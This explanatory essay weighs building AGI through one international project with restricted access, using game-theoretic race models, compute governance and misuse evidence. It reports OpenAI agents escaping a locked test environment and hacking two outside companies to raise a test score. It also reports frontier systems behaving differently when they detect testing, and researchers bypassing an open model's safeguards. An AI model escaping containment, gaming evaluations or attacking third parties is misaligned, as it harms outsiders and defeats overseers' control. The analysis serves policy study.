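# Building AGI through an international project before opening wider access

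## The proposal and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are competing to build it. Some researchers, laboratory leaders and policy analysts propose instead that one international project take the last steps to AGI under agreed safety rules, while everyone else stays below an agreed limit. Wider access would open only afterwards.

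The best-known form of the idea comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and a 2024 Nobel laureate in chemistry. He would like the world's leading researchers to finish building AGI together in an international equivalent of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states jointly funds and runs.

### What Hassabis said

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would favour a pause in work on bigger models if every other large AI company were willing. The pause would give regulation and society time to catch up. He said he thought so, and described an old dream of his that, as AGI came close, the best minds in the world would collaborate and do "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers,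 social scientists and economists helping to work out what people want from the technology. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

Hassabis made his support for a pause conditional on the world agreeing to at least some minimum standards. Without that, he said, a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless, and "international cooperation is a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright remarked that a laboratory head risks little by endorsing a pause that depends on all his competitors, since nobody expects them to agree soon. This is a fair point about the risk to Hassabis, but it leaves open whether the arrangement would be a good one if states could agree to it.

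Hassabis had called for international cooperation on AI before, and had doubted that it would be easy to achieve. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety, he argued that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules must be international. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) noted that he had no specific plan for achieving this. Two months later, when an interviewer asked what kept him up at night, he named cooperation among countries, companies and researchers on the way to "the final steps of AGI", according to Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. In June, he called international cooperation on AI regulation necessary but "difficult", according to an AFP report published by Geo.tv as *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says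 Google's AI chief* (2025).

In October 2023, Hassabis had used the CERN comparison for something smaller. He told the Guardian that month that he wanted oversight to start with a scientific panel like the one that reports on climate change (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). The longer extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* adds the later stages, which were "a Cern for AI safety" that does research and perhaps one day an auditor like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Between 2023 and 2026, Hassabis used the same name for two very different institutions, a laboratory that studies safety and a laboratory that builds AGI.

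He has not published a design for the second. In July 2026 he lobbied for a US-led standards body that would test frontier models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In August he stepped down as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change alongside model delays and a series of departures. He now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. According to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), he called AGI "close at hand" and said that leaving daily management would let him focus on how it develops more broadly.

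### The four parts of the proposal

A version definite enough to argue about has four parts:

1. A joint project. Several governments sponsor and oversee one effort to build AGI.
2. Exclusivity. Nobody outside that effort may develop AI beyond a set limit.
3. Safety rules on development. The project has to show that it can control one system before it builds a stronger one, and has to stop if it cannot.
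4. An end to the closed phase. The closed phase is the limited period in which only the joint project may build AGI and its sponsors restrict access to the systems. It finishes when the project meets the opening conditions, which are whatever someone must show or decide before access widens.

Each of the four parts serves a purpose that the other three cannot, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

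A national project is one sponsored by a single government. Even if it were careful and promised to share, other states would have no seat on its board and could not see inside it, so they would have good reason to treat it as a bid for supremacy and start their own projects. The sponsoring government could ban rival projects at home but would have to rely on pressure to stop them abroad.

If many governments instead build AGI together but let everyone else keep developing it, they add another competitor and the race continues. The project's staff would face the same choice that company staff face now, between stopping to check a worrying result and staying ahead. A public laboratory can still be worth having for other reasons, such as doing research that companies neglect.

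Without safety rules, an exclusive project would be an unconstrained monopoly. Having no competitors would let it be cautious, but it could still rush because of ambition, impatient sponsors, or pressure to deliver medical and economic gains sooner. The proposal's third part, the safety rules, requires it to be cautious.

If the closed phase has no end, the project becomes a permanent monopoly on what may be the most powerful technology anyone has built, and whoever ran it would have little reason to give it up. The promise to end the closed phase is also most of what the sponsors can offer to countries and companies that agree to stay out, so a vague promise weakens the project's exclusivity from the first day.

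Of the items on this list, Hassabis's remarks at Davos covered the joint project and, in the phrase about rigorous science, something like the safety rules. He at most implied exclusivity, by saying that a pause is no use unless the whole world agrees. He spoke of benefiting all of humanity but did not say how or when a closed phase would end.

### AGI, superintelligence and the frontier in December 2026

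The closed phase is supposed to cover the last steps to AGI, so its starting date depends on which definition of AGI is used. Hassabis uses a strict one. He told Perrigo that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and suggested testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. An expert council at the World Economic Forum uses a looser definition, under which a system qualifies if it can do tasks that demand human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. The closed phase may already be due under the looser definition, while under the strict one companies could keep building extremely capable systems outside any joint project for some time without taking a "final step". A treaty would therefore need a limit that inspectors can measure, rather than the word AGI alone.

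Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and it might follow soon after AGI. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate rapidly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on the same Davos panel as Hassabis that models good at coding and AI research help to produce the next generation of models, which are then better at the same work. He added that chip manufacture and training time would still limit the pace. Hassabis was less sure that this process could run without human involvement, and he thought such a system would carry its own risks. The disagreement matters for the proposal because if an intelligence explosion happened during the closed phase, that phase would begin with AGI and might end with something much stronger.

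A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In December 2026 the strongest ones open to the public are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and trail these by some months. The leading laboratories also keep stronger systems to themselves, so a kind of restricted phase already exists, on terms that each company sets. Frontier models now work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps on their own. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time at checkable tasks that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. Hassabis predicted in 2025 that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems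 in mathematics, but he sets a higher bar himself, which is a system that can think of a conjecture worth proving. Even so, a joint project founded today would start behind several private companies unless it absorbed them or used their work.

### Why copies cannot be recalled and training can be seen

The proposal takes the form it does partly because model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are stored in computer files. Anyone who has those files can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until its safeguards no longer work.

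A developer can offer access to a model without handing over the weights. Users then send requests to machines that the developer controls, and it can log those requests, refuse some of them or shut the service down. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order against Anthropic's most powerful models. The models froze overnight, Axios reported, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have had no effect on the copies other people already held. A developer that releases open weights publishes them for anyone to download. Each person who downloads them can make more copies, and nobody can shut down all of them. Once a model is released this way, Hassabis told Perrigo, the whole world can use it for anything. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, although at first only the thief has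 a copy.

Proliferation is the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI to more states, companies and individuals. It is hard to reverse because a government can open a closed model later but cannot close it again once the weights are released. This is the clearest reason for putting the closed phase first, although it doesn't establish how long that phase should last.

The other fact is that compute, the computing power developers use to train or run AI, depends on physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips, which a supplier can withhold and an inspector can count, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are intangible and easy to share. Large-scale training is difficult to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power.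 A few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Supply is also tight. In January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how fast AI could scale.

The unit for training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second, times the share of that speed it achieves in practice, times the seconds it runs. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, working at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Ten such chips would need a thousand times as long, or about 274 years.

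This is why many plans for exclusivity use a compute threshold, a legal limit on the FLOP used to train a model, above which a developer needs permission or may not train at all. It is also why verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, tends to start with chips and data centres. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so a limit on training does little to stop people from running a model whose weights have already got out. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Sastry and colleagues list several weak points of such rules, including better algorithms, better hardware and dangerous narrow models that need little compute.

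### Three things people call a "CERN for AI"

The CERN comparison has become popular, but it is confusing. The London think tank Chatham House describes an "increasingly prominent" proposal for an international research coalition in the spirit of CERN, a description that could mean at least three things.

Some people who propose an international project mean shared computing. University researchers and smaller countries cannot afford the chips that large companies buy, so governments would pool money for a facility that many groups could use. Sastry and colleagues discuss similar policies, including subsidised access and the redistribution of AI development across countries. The aim is to spread capability, which is close to the opposite of a closed phase.

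Others mean a safety laboratory, as Hassabis did in 2023. Its staff would study how to test and control advanced AI, while companies would continue building the models.

The remaining sense is a project that trains frontier models itself. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, describes this or something close to it in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*: many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian AI project, possibly spread over several sites. Sastry and colleagues call it a "joint AI megaproject" and list it separately from redistribution. The proposal for a joint first phase requires a project of this kind, since neither a computing centre nor a safety laboratory would take the final steps to AGI.

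European usage mixes these senses. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank CFG, starts from a call by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The laboratory it proposes would give leading researchers first-rate resources to build AI systems that people can trust. The blueprint also presents the laboratory as a remedy for Europe's scattered investment and weak venture capital. Such a laboratory might well build strong models, but if it is meant to help Europe catch up, it is one more competitor in the terms used above.

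### The first versions, in 2023

The investor Ian Hogarth described an early version of the idea in April 2023 in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He imagined an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would do all the work on what he called God-like AI, a term closer in meaning to superintelligence than to AGI. The law would forbid attempts to build it anywhere else. Products could leave the island for commercial use only after their makers had proved them safe. His proposal thus included exclusivity, safety rules and a condition for opening access. That condition is severe because nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, so the island could stay closed indefinitely. Two months later the British government chose Hogarth to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI.

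The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities treated the subject more systematically. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the jobs that international bodies might do and sorts them into four model institutions, two of which are relevant to the proposal.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or acquires cutting-edge AI and distributes it, above all to societies that the market serves badly. It most resembles Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Ho and colleagues also compared it with bodies that hold dangerous technology in trust, such as the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. They recognized that although the Collaborative's purpose would be to provide access, the potential for general-purpose AI to do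 harm as well as good limits how widely it could safely be distributed.

The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them compute and access to advanced models to work on technical ways to reduce the risks. Ho and colleagues likened this institution to CERN and to ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. They expected it to struggle to get access to companies' models, and they doubted whether it was worth drawing safety researchers away from the laboratories that make those models.

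So the body likened to CERN would not have built frontier models, and the body that might have built them was meant to spread access. Exclusivity depends on monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and those jobs went to a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues did link development to governance by suggesting, as speculation, that a share in jointly developed AI could give states a reason to accept the rules. Later designs, such as the exclusive consortium MAGIC and the "Intelsat for AGI", combined building AGI with restricting others in one plan.

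## Would a joint project make AGI safer than a race?

The safety argument for a joint project starts from what competition does to the people building AGI. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals who race to AGI trade safety for speed.
2. A failure would harm everyone, whoever built the system.
3. A joint project removes the reason to hurry.
4. The project would use the time it gains for safety.
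5. So AGI that governments build jointly is less likely to end in disaster than AGI that rivals race to build.

Disaster here mostly means loss of control, where people can no longer constrain a powerful system that acts against their intentions. Misuse by people who get access to AGI later is a separate danger. The conclusion also only compares a joint project with a race. A joint project could be safer than a race and still be very dangerous, and both could be worse than nobody building AGI for a while.

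### Whether rivals cut corners, and who the rivals are

Some of the evidence that competition erodes safety comes from people inside the companies. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". These employees are well placed to know, but the claim is also convenient for their companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's language.

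Yet OpenAI did pause its model training for a while after its AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies. Altman said the breach forced the pause. A company in a race can evidently stop after something has gone wrong. Stopping because something might go wrong is harder to justify, but a catastrophic risk calls for stopping beforehand.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a race could make AGI less safe. It would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. It would also draw money and researchers away from safety work, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to do safety research together. These are plausible mechanisms rather than measurements, so we can't use them to estimate how much a given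 amount of competition would reduce safety.

Safety and speed also conflict less than the first premise suggests. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that risk management is a core part of competing well. A developer whose system causes a scandal may lose more time than its precautions would have taken. But this reasoning works best for common, visible failures. Precautions against a rare catastrophe earn a company nothing until the catastrophe comes, so companies in a race would probably cut back on those first.

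It is also unclear who is racing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a government set on winning would not be expected to do. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to American companies and commentators. They warn that the story could come true if China starts to believe it.

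If this finding is right, the only clear race is between companies, most of them American, and the US government could slow those by law. An international project would be needed to slow the race only if governments were racing too, or if restraint in America let Chinese companies take the lead. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear the second possibility. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, so the finding could change quickly. For now, it is a reason to be cautious about any US-led project that excludes China, because such a project could start the race between governments that its founders feared.

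### Why a shared danger does not stop a race

OpenAI's runaway agents also harmed outsiders on a small scale. They broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test that neither company was running. A superintelligent system that escaped control could endanger everyone, including its developer. How likely this is remains very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

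*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a simple example to show why a danger to everyone may not make everyone careful. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, building halves the risk, so they build. Chinese leaders can reason the same way. How each side compares a disaster with its rival's success drives the race, and one model makes this comparison exact.

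### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning team succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

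A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's lead, meaning the difference between the two capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to choose a safety level just under *s* − *D*, and that is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking pays if

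*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, without giving the follower a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe, which is a level of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
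|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader takes only a quarter of the possible precautions. It takes all of them if enmity falls to 0.2, or if the lead grows to 0.8 and enmity stays the same.

The model therefore supports two rival policies. One is to merge the teams. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and they say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. Once every team has joined, there is no rival to overtake, and a single team only hurts itself by skimping on safety. The other is to extend the leading team's advantage, as advocates of a national sprint to AGI propose. The formula gives no reason to prefer either policy, so the choice has to rest on which one is achievable and what side effects it has.

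Which teams merge also matters. Imagine three teams with capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, and enmity of 0.8 between them. If the first two merge, their lead over the third is at least 0.3, and their safety rises from 0.25 to 0.375 or more. But if the two weaker teams merge and reach a combined capability of 0.95, the leader's safety falls to about 0.06. A public laboratory that helps the weaker teams catch up would make this race more dangerous. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay, reaches a similar conclusion without the model. It argues that pausing and merging all the companies would help safety but is probably unrealistic, and that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory starting two or three generations behind, would do little.

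Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.8, the formulas give a 37.5 percent chance of disaster for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and 75 percent for five. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

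More information about capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If all capabilities are public, the chances of disaster in the same example rise to about 59 percent for two teams and 79 percent for five, because teams that can see a close race give up most of their precautions. This complicates arms control, because an inspector who checks that a rival is keeping its promises may also find out how strong the rival is. If the agreement then collapses, the race that follows could be worse than the one the agreement replaced.

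### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Armstrong and colleagues take the race as given. Other authors ask whether states would choose to race in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, set up a game in which two countries each either keep to a baseline pace or accelerate. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra risk. (This *c* has nothing to do with capability in the earlier model.)

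A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. They end up with 5 each, although they would have had 6 each if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because once one country accelerates, both lose *c* whatever the other does, and the other does better by accelerating too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and verification is valuable in it because each side mostly needs to know what the other is doing.

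In the game, a joint project could also remove the prize for winning, which an agreement to go slowly leaves in place. If members share the benefits of AGI equally whoever does the work, *A* equals *B* and no member gains by accelerating, so any cost above zero makes restraint stable. This advantage depends on members believing that the benefits will be shared, because a member that thought it could seize the finished system would still expect to gain by accelerating.

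In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If the prize for being first outweighs the shared risk, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because those returns then count for more. Under a plan to join forces only for the last steps, countries would therefore have to cooperate when they are most tempted to defect. They might do better to sign an agreement early, even if the project itself doesn't start until those last steps.

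Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that each assumption makes racing more dangerous. A rival that expects to be overpowered has a reason to attack the leader's data centres first. An advantage that large would require very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. And whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own government and fellow citizens.

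They conclude from this that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table prints the 2 and the 0 in the opposite order, which would contradict the surrounding text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Such a low threshold would mean that even poor verification could be enough to prevent a race.

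But how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for ending up at an adversary's mercy. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe this outcome as a worst case for a state that wants to survive. If it is worth −90 instead, a state has to be about 92 percent sure of its rival's restraint before it holds back too. Restraint is still an equilibrium, as they argue, but their optimism about getting by with imperfect verification is no longer justified.

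*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Fear of losing does not change this threshold, but it does affect how much trust is needed, as the last example showed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also adds cumulative existential risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

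All of these results depend on what leaders believe. If US leaders think the danger is small and Chinese leaders think it is large, they are playing different games, and Abraham and colleagues say they left out such differences. The games also don't favour building AGI together over agreeing not to build it. Katzke and Futerman recommend verified restraint and mention a joint project only as something others have suggested. A joint project needs much the same verification, because it also depends on everyone outside it refraining from building AGI.

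### The case for a national lead

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for lengthening the lead in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He regards controlling systems much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem, and fears that it could go badly wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it then to work on alignment. He thinks a lead of a year or two would leave a reasonable margin for this, but a month or two would not. He considers an international safety treaty "fanciful", because any party could break out and race to superintelligence. He thinks the United States, once ahead, could set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

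This fits the model well and, unlike a joint project, doesn't need a rival's consent. But it is hard to lengthen a lead without increasing enmity. If a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and the effort doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety stays at 0.5. A government that announces it is seeking dominance should expect a similar result.

A project may not be able to keep its lead either. Katzke and Futerman point out that if spies can steal a project's research, rivals will keep pace with it, and if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack. A project might avoid both problems if it has good security and its rivals are afraid to escalate. Rendall and colleagues think the United States and China would be reluctant to strike each other because both have nuclear weapons, but do not rule out a strike if one side could see the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

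The leader also has to be willing to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment while announcing that it wants global dominance in AI. A lead of a year or two is also hard to achieve when the best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind the frontier. On balance, the argument works for a cautious leader who is far ahead and whose rivals do not panic, but it is less convincing as advice to a country only slightly ahead.

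### Whether the project would use its time well

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes the idea that a joint project would spend its extra time on safety. It argues that if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, an international body doesn't know either, just as alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better together than alone.

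Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that any team can reach complete safety by giving up enough speed. Suppose instead that with current knowledge nobody can get safety, *s*, above 0.1. Ending the race could then raise the leader's safety from, say, 0.05 to 0.1, which would make the joint project safer than the race but still likely to end in disaster.

The project's supporters can point to its rule against building a stronger system before it controls the last one. If no one could find a way to control a system, the rule would amount to a ban on building stronger ones, though research could continue. The disagreement is therefore about whether a real project would obey the rule. The supplement predicts that the project's leaders would see approving research as part of their job. To obey the rule, they would have to refuse thousands of proposals, probably over decades, while scientists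 promised them a cure for cancer.

Their two historical examples are accidents in which no competitor was about to win. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after delaying it three times in quick succession. At Chernobyl three months later, operators pressed on with a safety test that staff had failed to complete in 1982, 1984 and 1985. Two accidents chosen to fit a point cannot show how often this happens, and organisations also call off risky projects, which attracts less attention. But the accidents do show that embarrassment and impatient managers can cause hurry without a race, and a joint project would have plenty of both.

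Even leaders who wanted to obey the rule might not know when it applied. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A system could therefore pass the project's tests and still be unsafe. This is a reason to spend the early part of the closed phase developing better tests, before building much stronger systems.

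A slow approach also has a political drawback, because it prolongs the period in which states are unsure who is ahead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents differing views on whether this period of uncertainty or the race itself is the greater danger. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating could make relations between states more stable. A joint project would ease the uncertainty for members, who can see its progress, but would probably increase it for a major power left outside.

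### Losing parallel lines of research

Competing laboratories try different methods, which is a safety benefit that a merger could destroy. Suppose five groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding a reliable way to control AGI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project that commits to one method.

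Rivals could share a solution to alignment without a joint project. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what works. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents, however. If five groups each build AGI with an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 41 percent. Having several independent groups helps in the search for a method, but it adds risk when each group can launch a system that could escape. A well-designed project would have several teams try different methods of control, but make one common decision about whether to train the next system. Brundage proposes something similar,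 in which members accelerate safety research together and agree on a plan for scaling AI up safely.

Teams inside one project would still share a budget, managers and probably views on which ideas to take seriously, so their chances of success would not be fully independent. An agreement could preserve more variety in research by letting outside laboratories do safety research on models below the limit. Some control methods may behave differently on stronger systems, so outside researchers would need the project to test those methods on its own models.

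## Does holding back wider access reduce the danger, and for how long?

Even if a joint project built AGI that its staff could control, someone would still have to decide who else may use it. The second argument for the proposal is that access should stay narrow for a while, because some people would misuse AGI and society needs time to prepare. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI capabilities are dangerous if very many people have them.
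2. Nobody can recall model weights after their release.
3. Defences against misuse take time to build.
4. Holding back access delays the spread of dangerous capabilities for long enough to build the defences.
5. So a period of restricted access reduces the harm from misuse.

The argument for holding back access does not depend on the one about racing. Governments could build AGI together and publish the weights on the day they finished, and companies can restrict access without any joint project. The closest thing so far to a trial of a closed phase came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations that secure software.

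### When irreversible release is a reason to wait

The premise about recall is the most secure of the four, since nobody can withdraw weights that other people have already copied. The developer also loses the chance to repair safeguards when users find ways around them, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

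But irreversibility is a reason to wait only if waiting improves something. Suppose open weights would bring benefits worth 10, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model turns out to be dangerous and does harm worth 50 instead. Publishing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 on average. If a year's delay reduces the benefits to 9 but reveals whether the model is dangerous, the developer can publish only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. If nobody learns anything or builds any defences in that year, the risk is unchanged, and publishing after the delay is worth only 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50, or 3.1.

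Wider access has real benefits, and AISI mentions private hosting, adaptation to special purposes and some kinds of safety research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Models this small would fall far below any limit aimed at AGI, so a closed phase need not restrict them. It would delay access to the strongest systems, mostly for people with no harmful purpose.

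### Attackers already use cheap open models

The best evidence that wide access can be dangerous comes from cybersecurity. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers use software that security teams wrote to test their own defences, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs and greater speed largely to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models", or with access to closed models through illegal resellers.

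The NCSC also reported that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, which weakens the case for restriction. Keeping weights closed also doesn't keep every criminal out, because some get access through resellers, although a company can cut off a reseller once it notices one.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model for hacking when the rise began. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques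 failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

A test by the research group Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to find the flaws, then built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of compute each. Setting up the experiment cost more than $100,000, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed.

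Laboratory demonstrations do not show that attackers have used a model to cause harm. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly blamed the model for a serious attack (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). At the start of November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC reported a marked rise three weeks later. A quiet month or two after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release was safe. It remains unclear how many of the autumn's attacks would have happened without open models, since attackers could also buy resold access to closed ones.

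### What AI did for novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the usual example of a capability that nobody wants many people to have, because one success could be a catastrophe. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 100 people who try have about a 1 percent chance of at least one success, and 10,000 people have about a 63 percent chance. Wider access raises the number of people who try with AI help, so it can raise the overall risk even if the help improves each person's chances only a little.

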